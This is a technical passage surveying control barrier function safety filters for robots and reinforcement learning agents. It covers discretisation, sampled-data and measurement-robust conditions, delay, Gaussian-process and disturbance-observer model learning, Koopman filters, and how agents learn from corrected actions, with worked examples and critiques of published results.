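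The car tolerates fairly long steps because holding a braking action slows it down, so h falls more and more slowly. The initial rate of fall is at most α times the initial h, so h takes at least 1/α seconds to reach zero, and any shorter step keeps the car in the set. The limit is one second with α = 1 and 0.2 s with α = 5. A car coasting at 10 m/s with h = 2 m satisfies the condition with α = 5, but half a second later h is −3 m and full braking can no longer prevent a crash.

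A discrete-time CBF includes the time step in its definition. Let F(x, u) be the state one step after x when the system holds u. Then h is a discrete-time CBF if every state in the safe set has an available action such that

h(F(x, u)) ≥ ρh(x),

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. After k steps, h is at least ρᵏ times its starting value. With a step of 0.5 s and ρ = e^(−0.5), which matches α = 1, the car has to brake at about 3.3 m/s² instead of 3.

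With this condition, the filter's problem is usually no longer a QP, because the action enters h(F(x, u)) nonlinearly, as it does for the car. The condition also applies only at the updates, so the system could leave the set and return between them.

### How large the discretisation error is

Yang and colleagues ask instead what happens when a discrete-time simulator uses the ordinary continuous-time filter. They treat a single integrator, a system whose action is its velocity, and let μ(Δt) be the largest error that a straight-line approximation of h makes over one step of length Δt. After k steps,

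h(x_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(x₀) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The last term has the form D/α, with μ(Δt)/Δt, the rate at which discretisation reduces the margin, in place of D. The term approaches zero as the time step shrinks, because μ(Δt) shrinks faster than Δt.

As an example, a robot must stay inside a circular pen with a radius of 5 m, and h = (25 − r²)/10, where r is its distance from the centre. Near the fence, h is close to the remaining distance in metres. If the robot moves along the fence at 1 m/s, the barrier condition holds, but moving in a straight line for a 0.1 s step takes it about 1 mm outwards. So μ is 0.001, and with α = 1 the error term is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, or 1 cm. A robot that keeps circling settles about 1 cm outside the fence, where the filter's inward correction of a tenth of that distance per step balances the outward 1 mm. With a step of 0.01 s, it settles about 1 mm outside.

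The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The system is a single integrator, so it does not cover the car, whose action is an acceleration.
- The function h is continuously differentiable, and the filtered action is a Lipschitz function of the state that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere.
- The filtered system never leaves some closed and bounded set K, over which μ is the worst case.
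- The product αΔt is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Random exploration violates the assumption about the action, but the same algebra works if μ is the worst error over all actions the filter might execute. The assumption about K is harder to avoid, because the designer must know in advance that the system stays within some bounded region. Yang and colleagues conclude that steps of 0.01 s or less, typical of physics simulators, are small enough for the continuous-time filter. This is reasonable for slow robots, but the theorem gives no such threshold, and the error depends on speed, on α and on how sharply h curves. Their humanoid robot also needs a simplified model, in which the body moves at the commanded velocity, so any failure to follow that command adds to the error.

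### Safety between updates

A real machine keeps moving between updates, so researchers have developed conditions for sampled-data systems, in which the state changes continuously but the action changes only at fixed times. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several ways to calculate the margin needed to keep the system safe between updates.

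A simple method bounds how far the state can move during a time step. If the state changes at a rate of at most V, it moves by at most VT in a step of length T. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the barrier condition, the condition can worsen by at most LVT during the step, so the filter requires a margin of LVT at the start. The system then has to stop approaching the edge of the safe set while h is still LVT/α, which makes the unusable margin in h proportional to T.

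Breeden and colleagues lose much less of the set by bounding the curvature of h instead. Suppose dh/dt can fall at a rate of at most M during a step. At time t within the step, h is at least h₀ + t(dh/dt)₀ − ½Mt², where the subscript marks values at the start. Their filter requires

(dh/dt)₀ ≥ −(γ/T)h₀ + ½MT,

for a chosen γ between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the previous expression gives

h(t) ≥ (1 − γt/T)h₀ + ½Mt(T − t),

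and neither term is negative at any time from 0 to T. The system therefore stays safe throughout the step. The lost part of the set now has a depth of MT²/(2γ), so halving the step reduces it by a factor of four.

The conditions were tested on a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle. With a step of 0.1 s, the loss in h was at least 0.54 units for the method based on distance moved and 0.013 for the one based on curvature. It was about 10⁴² units for an earlier formula whose margin grew exponentially with the step, which makes that formula useless at this step size. Only the filters based on curvature let the vehicle through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

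A margin helps only if the machine has an action that can meet it. Breeden and colleagues prove that a small enough time step always works if, everywhere in the safe set, some action exceeds the ordinary barrier condition by a fixed amount. The car with h = d − v²/10 fails this test, because full braking on the edge of the safe set only just satisfies the condition. The car is still safe with short steps, for the reason given above, but other machines may not be.

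*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the current value of h with its predicted value at the end of the step and adds a margin for the time between. It needs no derivatives of h, so relative degree does not matter. The designer still has to find a set in which an acceptable action always exists. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates a backup policy as the computer will run it, with each action held for a full step. The resulting safe set is control-invariant for a controller with the same step.

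*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations and proves that a slightly expanded set stays invariant if the updates are frequent enough. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the approach to groups of robots, which may include adversarial members, and bounds the error between updates.

Other sources of error can matter more than the time step. In a numerical example in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023), increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the required margin only from 32.0 to 34.8. Most of the margin was needed even at the shortest step, so a faster computer would have helped little.

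### When the filter has the wrong state

The filter calculates h and its derivatives at the estimated state x̂, not the true state x. The policy also uses x̂, but only the error in the filter's calculation affects safety.

Suppose the car's sensors report a distance of 14 m and a speed of 10 m/s, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. In the worst case, the car is 13.5 m away and moving at 10.5 m/s. The margin h is then about 2.5 m instead of 4 m, and the car must brake at 3.8 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². The speed error reduces the margin more than the distance error does, because at 10 m/s each extra metre per second adds about 2 m to the stopping distance.

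For the car, the worst case is obvious. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give a condition for systems where it is not. They assume that the distance between x̂ and x is at most a known number e. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are Lipschitz constants of L_f h, αh and L_g h, the three parts of the barrier condition can change by at most L₁e, L₂e and L₃e‖u‖ between the two states. The filter subtracts all three:

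L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − e(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂).

A function h is a measurement-robust CBF if some action always satisfies this condition (with strict inequality, in the paper's definition). The ‖u‖ term is included because a large action based on a wrong state can do a lot of harm. It also turns the QP into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve but which standard solvers can still handle.

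Because this condition is more general, it makes the filter more cautious. With Lipschitz constants for the states near the reading, the car brakes at about 4.5 m/s², although 3.8 m/s² would be enough. The car brakes harder than necessary because the condition adds up the worst change in each of its parts, even though no single state produces all of them. If e is too large, no action satisfies the condition.

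Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the condition with a backup policy, so that the safe set also accounts for the machine's dynamics. They simulated a Segway that drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross, with a position estimate that was always 0.4 m behind the true position. With the ordinary filter, the Segway left the safe set after 3 s, although the estimate stayed inside. With the robust filter, both stayed inside. They also ran the method on a physical Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

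Nanayakkara and colleagues treat a sensor error as an error in the action. If the measured state is off by at most e, and the filter's output changes by at most L_k per unit of distance between states, the action is off by at most L_k e. The two-term margin then protects the original set as long as L_k e ≤ γ₁. The filter does not need a value for e to run. If L_k e exceeds γ₁, a larger set stays invariant, provided e stays within further limits. But increasing γ₁ and γ₂ can make the filter more sensitive to the state, which raises L_k and eventually reduces the protection.

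In their simulated corridor, a vehicle had to stay within 1 unit of the centre line, and a deliberately misleading error made it appear closer to the centre than it was. At an error level of 0.1, the vehicle left the corridor with an ordinary CBF filter and with a filter that had only the quadratic term. With both terms, it stayed inside up to a higher error threshold. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error level of 0.1, it stayed near the centre instead of following its reference path.

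### Obstacles on an uncertain side

A filter that requires each action to be safe for every state the robot might be in can also force the robot to stop. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the robot may be slightly to the left or right of its estimated position, steering left is safe for some of the possible states and unsafe for others. The same is true of steering right, so stopping may be the only action the filter allows.

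*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) avoids this with a filter that takes the worst value of L_f h + αh over all possible states but evaluates L_g h only at the estimate, so it can commit to one side. For the car with uncertain readings, the filter requires about 4.0 m/s² of braking, which is more than the necessary 3.8 but less than the 4.5 required by the Lipschitz version.

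The true barrier condition can then fail only because of the term [L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)]u, the difference between the action's effect on h at the true state and at the estimated state. After choosing an action, the filter can calculate the largest reduction this term could cause and check whether the remaining surplus is at least that large. If so, the action is provably safe for every state within the error bound. Otherwise, the action may still be safe, but this check does not prove it.

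Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation. They trained it first to imitate the calculation and then, in simulated runs, to use a smaller margin where the runs were safer than necessary. This version has no formal guarantee.

The comparison used a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. The table shows the results at an error level of 0.3.

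| Filter | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One action safe for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, neural network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

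Rober and colleagues describe the filter that requires one action for all possible states as overly conservative. On the quadrotor, this seems a minor problem because 98% of the filter's runs reached the goal, only about 0.1 s later than with the new filters. Its computing time was the bigger drawback. The filter caused more hesitation in a simpler two-dimensional task.

On a real four-legged robot, researchers tested the neural version against an ordinary CBF in ten trials each. The robot's position estimate fell behind by up to 18% of the distance travelled, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the neural one. If the two filters were equally good, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that all three collisions happened with the ordinary one, so the trial counts alone are weak evidence.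 The recorded paths strengthen the evidence by showing that the position errors caused the collisions. The researchers also gave the neural filter an error bound that covered both the added error and the growing drift. A robot in an unfamiliar place would need some way to obtain that bound.

### Delay

Sensor delay makes measurements inaccurate. If the car travels at 10 m/s and its distance reading is 0.1 s old, the wall is 1 m closer than the reading. Slow actuators have a similar effect. If the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, a car that coasts to the edge of the safe set at 10 m/s travels another 2 m before it slows, and it hits the wall at 4.5 m/s, as it did with worn brakes.

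A known delay is easier to handle than random noise. The filter can use the model and the commands sent but not yet applied to predict the state when the new action takes effect, then apply the barrier condition to that state. If the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.2 s, the filter has to use the worst-case delay or treat the difference as measurement error, which is up to 1 m for the car at 10 m/s.

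### Assumptions and repairs

| Assumption | What breaks it | Effect on the guarantee | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drift f is correct | A slope or wind | The system keeps only h ≥ −D/α | Add D to the barrier condition |
| The actuator strength g is correct | Brakes that deliver 80% of the command | The error grows with the action | Plan for the weakest response, or add a margin that depends on L_g h |
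| The action limits are correct | Full braking of 4 m/s² instead of 5 | The safe set is no longer control-invariant | Derive a new h for the weaker limit |
| h measures the real margin | A wall 1 m closer than the map shows | The edge shifts by 1 m, whatever α is | Subtract the largest possible error from h |
| The filter runs continuously | An action held for a whole time step | h can fall faster than −αh between updates | Shorten the step, or use a sampled-data condition |
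| The filter has the true state | Noise, drift or a misleading camera image | h can be negative while the filter calculates a positive value | Use a measurement-robust condition with a known error bound |
| Actions take effect at once | Old readings or slow brakes | The machine uses up margin before it responds | Predict the state at the end of the delay |
| Extra action is available for the margin | A safe set that already requires full braking at its edge | The robust condition has no solution there | Use a smaller safe set that leaves some braking in reserve |

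## Learning the model error during exploration

An agent can measure the model's error as it explores. At each step, the error is the difference between the next state the filter's model predicts and the one the sensors measure. As measurements accumulate, the filter can guard against a smaller error and permit more actions. The agent then reaches states that the initial, more conservative filter ruled out, and collects measurements there too.

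### How measurements loosen the filter

Many designers use a Gaussian process (GP) for this, a regression method that returns an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ at every state. The designer first chooses a kernel k(s, s′), which sets how strongly the errors at two states should resemble each other. The kernel usually falls with distance, so a measurement says a lot about nearby states and little about distant ones. Given a list y of measurements, the GP returns

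μ(s) = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

Here K contains the kernel values between the measured states, k* contains those between s and each measured state, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

Suppose an unmapped slope adds 0.3 m/s² to the car's acceleration. Before any data arrive, the GP's estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The filter allows for the estimate plus two standard deviations. The table shows how the limit changes at 14 m and 10 m/s with α = 1. It assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and that every measurement at that spot is 0.3 m/s².

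| Measurements | Estimate (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) | Slope allowed for (m/s²) | Largest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.48 | −3.48 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3.40 |

With perfect knowledge of the slope, the limit would be −3.30. The first measurement provides most of the gain, but only near where it was taken. With a common bell-shaped kernel and a length scale of 5 m, after one measurement at 14 m from the wall, the filter still allows for 0.98 m/s² of model error at 9 m, almost as much as before.

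The first drive has to be safe without any data, so the designer needs some prior knowledge. The initial band must be wide enough to contain the true error. If the slope added 1.5 m/s², a first filter that allows for only 1 m/s² would be wrong. The band must also be narrow enough that the brakes can overcome the largest error in it. Allowing for 1 m/s² leaves 4 m/s² of usable braking, so the car has to start in the smaller set d ≥ v²/8. If the designer could only bound the slope's effect at 5 m/s², even full braking might not slow the car, so it could never safely set off to collect data. The designer also needs to know roughly what each action does, and needs a function h whose safe set is control-invariant for the real machine.

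### RL-CBF

Cheng and colleagues built this loop into RL-CBF, their 2019 combination of a CBF filter with model-free learning. They write the dynamics in discrete time as

s(t+1) = f(s) + g(s)a + e(s),

where f and g now predict the next state instead of a rate of change, and e is the unknown error. After each step, subtracting f(s) + g(s)a from the observed next state gives one measurement of e. The GP turns these measurements into a band μ(s) ± kσ(s), where k = 2 gives 95% confidence at a given state.

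The filter uses the discrete-time barrier condition, with the constant ρ written as 1 − η. Cheng and colleagues use only affine functions, h = p·s + q, where p is a vector and q is a number. The barrier condition then becomes

p·[f(s) + g(s)a + μ(s)] − k|p|·σ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

where |p| contains the absolute values of p's entries and ε is slack. The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies this condition and the actuator limits, with an enormous penalty on slack, such as 10¹².

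With an affine h, the filter remains a QP in discrete time, but it would not with the car's function d − v²/10. An affine h also makes the worst error in the band simple to find, because each component of e affects h in proportion to one entry of p. Cheng and colleagues note that their framework could support more general functions, but with an affine h a designer has to build the safe set from flat-sided pieces. A flat-sided set drawn inside a control-invariant set may not be control-invariant itself.

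If the slack never exceeds ε, the condition gives

h(t+1) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)[h(t) + ε/η].

The system therefore stays in a larger set, here h ≥ −ε/η, as with the D/α bound for model errors. With η = 0.1 and slack of at most 0.02 m, the system could be 0.2 m outside the safe set. The lemma also requires the slack to stay below ε in the added strip, where the system has no margin left and may need more slack than before.

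RL-CBF also carries old corrections forward. Suppose the first policy proposes +2 m/s² at 14 m and the filter subtracts 5 to reach −3. In the next round, the algorithm adds that −5 to the new policy's output before filtering. If the policy still outputs +2, the sum is already −3 and the filter leaves it unchanged, so learning continues from the action the car executed. Computing these sums exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a QP for each one. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to predict the total of the past corrections. The current filter still checks the final sum, so an inaccurate prediction does not weaken the safety argument, but it does invalidate their bound on how much performance can drop between successive policies, which they proved for one learning algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

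### The pendulum and the line of cars

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in simulation with TRPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another standard model-free algorithm. In the first task, the agent used a motor to balance a pendulum upright and had to keep its tilt within 1 radian (57 degrees). In the filter's model, the pendulum's mass and length were each 40% too high. In the second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a gap of at least 2 m, while the reward encouraged 3 m. The filter's model left out drag and predicted the neighbouring drivers' behaviour inaccurately, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration.

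The filtered agents did not leave the safe set in either task. Without the filter, both algorithms tilted the pendulum far beyond the limit, and almost all their car-following trials included collisions, even late in training. The first filtered policy held the pendulum near the edge of its permitted range, because it pushed outwards and the filter corrected it only as much as necessary. By the last policy, the filter no longer intervened. Filtered DDPG never learned to drive well in traffic but still kept a safe distance, which is good evidence that safety did not depend on the quality of the policy.

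The theory assumes that the model error e(s) depends only on the state, as the effect of drag does, but the pendulum's error also depends on the torque, because the model has the wrong mass and length. The same torque accelerates the real pendulum about 2.7 times as much as the model predicts (1.4 × 1.4² ≈ 2.7). At full torque and a tilt of 1 radian, the model underestimates the motor's contribution to acceleration by about 29 rad/s² and gravity's by less than 4 rad/s². A GP that takes only the state as input averages the error over the torques the agent recently applied there, and that average shifts as the policy changes. The motor's extra acceleration helps when the filter pushes the pendulum back towards upright, but it is dangerous when the filter permits an outward push.

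The band can also widen again during training. Fitting a GP to N measurements takes time proportional to N³, so Cheng and colleagues kept only the latest batch of about 1,000. If the agent stays away from a region for a while, the GP no longer has measurements from there.

### One state or a whole run

Cheng and colleagues state that the safe set is forward-invariant with probability 1 − δ, which is 95% for k = 2. Their proof relies on the confidence band at every step, but the 95% applies to a single state. If the errors at successive steps were independent, the probability that the band holds throughout a 100-step run would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Only errors in one direction threaten safety, and the probability that none of those falls outside the band during the run would be about 8%.

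Real errors are correlated. If the GP underestimates the slope at 14 m, it probably does so at 13.9 m too, so failures cluster and many runs contain none. The probability of a run without failures ranges from about 95%, when a single error decides the whole run, to almost zero, when failures never coincide. The 95% figure alone does not determine where a real machine lies in this range.

A designer can widen the band to cover a whole run. Dividing the permitted 5% among 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each, which raises k from 2 to about 3.5. For 100,000 steps, k is about 5. A modest increase in k therefore supports a much stronger statement, but the calculation ignores how the GP's errors influence the agent's path. Where the GP underestimates the slope, the filter permits faster driving, and an agent that earns reward for speed will tend to go there.

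A uniform bound solves this problem because it holds at all states simultaneously. The designer can obtain one by laying a grid over the state space, making the band wide enough to hold at every grid point at once, and adding an allowance for the states between them. With 10,000 grid points and a total failure probability of 5%, k is about 4.6. The designer must restrict the states to a bounded region and know how quickly the true error and the GP's outputs can change from one state to the next. The kernel also has to describe the real error correctly. A length scale of 5 m, for example, implies that road conditions change gradually. If a wet patch begins abruptly, the GP's band may be narrow and miss the true error just past the patch's edge, and raising k from 2 to 4.6 does not guarantee that the band will contain it.

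Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) argue in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* that RL-CBF computes the band incorrectly. They warn that its method can underestimate the error, especially when data are scarce, and recommend a more rigorous bound from Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019).

### A limit on the angle alone

Even a perfect error band would not make every safe set control-invariant. Cheng and colleagues define the pendulum's safe region by its angle only, so a pendulum at 0.9 radians is inside the region even if it is moving outward at 5 rad/s. At its torque limit of 15, the motor can decelerate the real pendulum at about 33 rad/s² after accounting for gravity. The pendulum therefore needs about 0.38 radians to stop (5²/(2 × 33)) but has only 0.1 before leaving the region. The same problem arises in traffic, where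 a car 3 m behind another satisfies the 2 m limit however fast it is closing in.

It is still plausible that the pendulum never exceeded the angle limit in the experiment, because a filter can keep it out of states from which the motor cannot stop it in time. The barrier condition allows the pendulum to cover at most a fraction η of the remaining angle in each step. If a step lasts 0.05 s and η is 0.2, the outward speed is limited to 4 rad/s for each radian that remains. Following that speed limit requires a deceleration of at most 16 rad/s² within the last radian, which the motor can easily supply. A pendulum that starts slowly would then always be able to stop. With η close to 1, the filter would let it move much too fast to stop in time. Whether the filter can enforce the angle limit therefore depends on η, the starting speed and the motor. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume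 a valid safe set.

### Disturbance observers

The filter needs the model error only at the present state, so it does not have to learn the error everywhere. A disturbance observer estimates that one value by running a predictor alongside the machine:

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + ŵ − a(x̂ − x)

Here x̂ is the predicted state, a is a positive constant and ŵ is the estimated error in the dynamics. Every T seconds, the observer converts the gap between prediction and measurement into a new estimate:

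ŵ = −(x̂ − x)·a/(e^(aT) − 1)

On a slope that adds 0.3 m/s², the car's speed after 0.01 s is about 0.003 m/s higher than predicted. With a = 1, the update converts that gap into an estimate of 0.297 m/s², which is within 1% of the true value. The observer uses no kernel or stored data.

The observer also needs prior knowledge. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan assume known limits on the error's size at one reference state and on how quickly it changes between states. Until the first update, the filter guards against the largest error these limits allow. Afterwards it uses the estimate and guards only against the remaining uncertainty, which shrinks towards zero as T does. Sensor noise prevents T from becoming very small. With T = 0.01 s, an error of 0.01 m/s in the measured speed changes the estimated slope by about 1 m/s², three times the slope itself. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan also find their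 error bound too cautious in most cases and suggest replacing it with a tighter one from simulations, but the proof would then no longer hold.

They compared the observer with their own implementation of RL-CBF, using soft actor-critic as the learner in both. In a simulated navigation task on slippery ground, the observer's filter had no violations. The GP's filter had a violation rate of 12% in the first 50 of 200 episodes and zero in the last 50. In the harder task, a quadrotor with limited thrust had to follow a path inside a circle. The table shows the violation rates for this task during training. The last column is for a policy that had already trained on the uncorrected model.

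| Episodes | Observer | GP | GP with a pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The observer's filter still failed often at first because nobody had checked that h was a valid barrier function under the thrust limits and disturbances. That flaw also affected the GP's filter, so only part of its failure rate comes from poor estimates. The comparison also does not replicate RL-CBF, whose affine functions cannot describe a circle exactly. But the observer's estimates were within 5% of the true disturbance from the start, while the GP's were still worse after 600,000 steps, which is convincing evidence that the observer learns faster on this task.

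An observer does not store where model errors occurred. If the last 20 m of road are wet, it detects the loss of grip only once the car is on the wet part, perhaps too late to stop. A GP trained on data from the wet patch, collected during an earlier, slower approach, can predict the loss of grip before the car reaches it, so the filter can act in advance.

*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) combines the two ideas. A neural network learns the lasting part of the model error, and an observer estimates what remains, such as the effect of changing wind. The network has separate outputs for the drift and for the effect of the action, so it can represent the kind of motor error the pendulum had.

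Kalaria and colleagues tested the combination of a neural network and an observer on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. The car drove back and forth across a 4.2 m square arena with a central circular hazard of radius 0.8 m. Its policy had already learned in simulation to reach the goals without hitting the walls, but it first met the hazard on the real car. Each method then trained for ten minutes. The car spent an average of 146.1 time steps per trip in violation without a filter, 7.33 with the neural network alone, 2.60 with the observer alone and 2.07 with both. None of the filters eliminated violations, and most of the improvement over the network alone came from the observer. The gap between 2.60 and 2.07 is too small to rank those two methods, since the paper does not report how much the results varied between runs.

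### Exploring inside the learned model

Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, let the agent explore in simulation while the real machine stays protected. Their algorithm is given g but not the drift f, which it represents as a weighted sum of functions that the designer chooses, and it estimates the weights as the machine runs. At each moment it picks unvisited states near the current one, uses the learned model to calculate how well the policy would do there, and improves the policy. The simulated policy runs without a safety filter, so it can take any action.

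On the real machine, Cohen and Belta add a safeguarding term to the policy's action. They build it from a function B that is zero at the target state and grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. The term, −c g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ with c a positive constant, pushes the system away from the edge.

For example, suppose a robot's action is its velocity, its target is x = 0 and it must stay below x = 1. With B = (1/(1 − x) − 1)² and c = 0.001, the push is 0.008 at x = 0.5, 1.8 at x = 0.9 and almost 2,000 at x = 0.99. If an unknown but bounded drift moves the robot towards the edge, the push will eventually exceed the drift. The filter therefore needs neither the drift nor an error band, and a poor model harms the agent's learning but not its safety. However, the proof assumes that actions have no limits. If a car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the proof no longer applies once the brakes reach that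 limit.

Cohen and Belta tested the method on two small simulated systems. The first system left the safe set several times under a policy without the safeguarding term. It also left under a policy that learned from a penalty for approaching the edge, because the system reached the edge before the policy had learned to avoid it. With the safeguarding term, the system stayed inside. In the second test, a robot had to reach a target behind a round obstacle. A fixed controller with the safeguarding term left the robot stuck at the obstacle, while the learning policy kept changing and eventually steered the robot around it.

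### A linear model of a nonlinear machine

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, learn the whole dynamics model from data instead of correcting a rough one. They describe the machine with a longer list of numbers z, made up of the original state and 32 nonlinear functions of it. A linear model, z(t+1) ≈ Az + Bu, can then approximate nonlinear motion. The approach is named after the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of a state change over time. Using z also eases the restriction to affine h. For the car, including v² in z would make d − v²/10 affine in z, so the filter would remain a QP.

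The linear model is never exact, so the filter adds a margin m:

h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + m

Kushwaha and Biron fit the model to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then measure its errors in predicting h on 2,000 further steps and set the margin m to the 95th percentile of those errors. Both the model and the margin stay fixed while the agent learns, so exploration does not make this filter more accurate.

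They tested it with soft actor-critic on a cart that balances a pole (CartPole), a quadrotor, and two simulated running robots (Walker and HalfCheetah) that had to stay below a speed limit. The table gives the share of time steps that violated a constraint at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Margin m | Without filter | With filter | Lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 1.94 |
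| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 1.81 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | about 0.3 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | −7.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | −18.8 |

The quadrotor had to stay above a minimum height, but its thrust cannot change its height directly. Kushwaha and Biron therefore used a weighted sum of height and vertical speed as h, which made the action's modelled effect on h about 40 times larger.

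On the running robots, the model was too inaccurate for the filter to work. A foot hitting the ground changes the robot's speed abruptly, and a linear model with 32 smooth extra functions cannot reproduce the jump. Adding more functions did not help much. The resulting margins m were large. With η = 0.9, the condition forces h to rise whenever it is below m/η. HalfCheetah would therefore have to stay about 2 units of speed below its limit and Walker about 0.8, whereas the same calculation gives 1 mm for the cart.

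When a robot was far over the speed limit, probably no available action satisfied the filter's condition, and slack absorbed the difference. This is consistent with the frequent use of slack that Kushwaha and Biron report. They instead say that the filter switched itself off because the right-hand side of the condition was negative, so every action satisfied it. But at h = −7.8, the right-hand side for Walker is −0.78 + 0.70, or about −0.08. To satisfy the condition, the robot would have to lose almost all of its excess speed in one step, which is practically impossible. The linear model was probably also little use for working out how to slow down, because the effect of a leg's motor on forward speed depends on whether the foot is touching the ground.

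Changing η did not fix the filter. In single runs on Walker, the filter overrode 85% of the actions with η = 0.7, and the robot hardly learned to walk. With η = 0.5, the condition was impossible to satisfy in most steps, and the violation rate rose to 84.5%. A method that only limits the expected total cost had a violation rate of 3.3% on the same robot, so a filter with a bad model can be less safe than no filter.

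There are also reasons to be cautious about the zero violations reported for CartPole. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, and h was its distance from each limit, so the smaller of the two distances could never exceed 0.2 m. The reported minimum is 1.94, which would fit a limit of roughly 2 m. In that case, zero violations would be weak evidence that the cart stayed within 0.2 m. The benchmark's own cost score for balancing was 9.6 both with and without the filter, although the reported violation rate was 0% with it and 23% without it. h was also negative early in training and rose above zero within the first 20,000 of 150,000 steps, so the 0% rate does not cover all of exploration.

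The margin has the same weakness as the GP's band, since it covers 95% of single steps and not a whole run. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that covering 1,000 steps and two barrier functions with 98% probability would take about 100,000 measurements. With their 2,000 measurements, the formula returns an infinite margin, which no action could satisfy. The measurements also came from random actions, while a trained robot runs much faster and reaches different states. Kushwaha and Biron recommend checking during training whether the actual errors stay within the margin. A designer can at least calculate m before training starts, and a value as large as Walker's is a clear reason not to rely on the filter. A small value is less informative, because it describes only the states that random actions reached.

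## How the agent learns from corrected actions

Each correction complicates learning, however accurate the filter's model is. For example, when the car is 14 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with α = 1, the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the filter makes the car brake at 3 m/s² instead. The reward and next state result from the braking, but the agent has to use them to improve a policy that proposed accelerating.

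Most algorithms that engineers combine with filters are actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates value, the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on. An action-value critic q(x, u) gives the value of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards, while a state-value critic v(x) depends only on the state. On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy collected, while off-policy algorithms can also reuse data from older or different policies, kept in a replay buffer.

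Designers deal with the two actions in four main ways:

| Treatment | Action stored | What the algorithm updates | Suitable algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the filter as part of the environment | Proposed | Policy and critic, both for proposed actions | On-policy and off-policy |
| Record the executed action | Executed | Critic for executed actions; policy for unfiltered proposals | Off-policy |
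| Differentiate through the QP | Executed | Critic for executed actions; policy through the filter's derivative | Mainly off-policy, with an action-value critic |
| Penalise the size of the correction | Proposed, with a reduced reward | Policy and critic, both for proposed actions | On-policy and off-policy |

### Which action to store

An on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, each action u shifts the mean in proportion to (u − m)/s² times how much better than average the result was.

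Suppose the mean m is −2 m/s², the standard deviation s is 2 m/s², and braking at 3 m/s² is better than average. If the algorithm stores the proposed action u, the factor (u − m)/s² averages about +0.25 over the proposals that the filter changes to −3. The update raises the mean, so more proposals land above −3 and the car brakes at exactly 3 m/s² more often. If the algorithm stores the executed action instead, the factor is (−3 + 2)/4 = −0.25, so the mean falls and the car brakes at exactly 3 m/s² less often.

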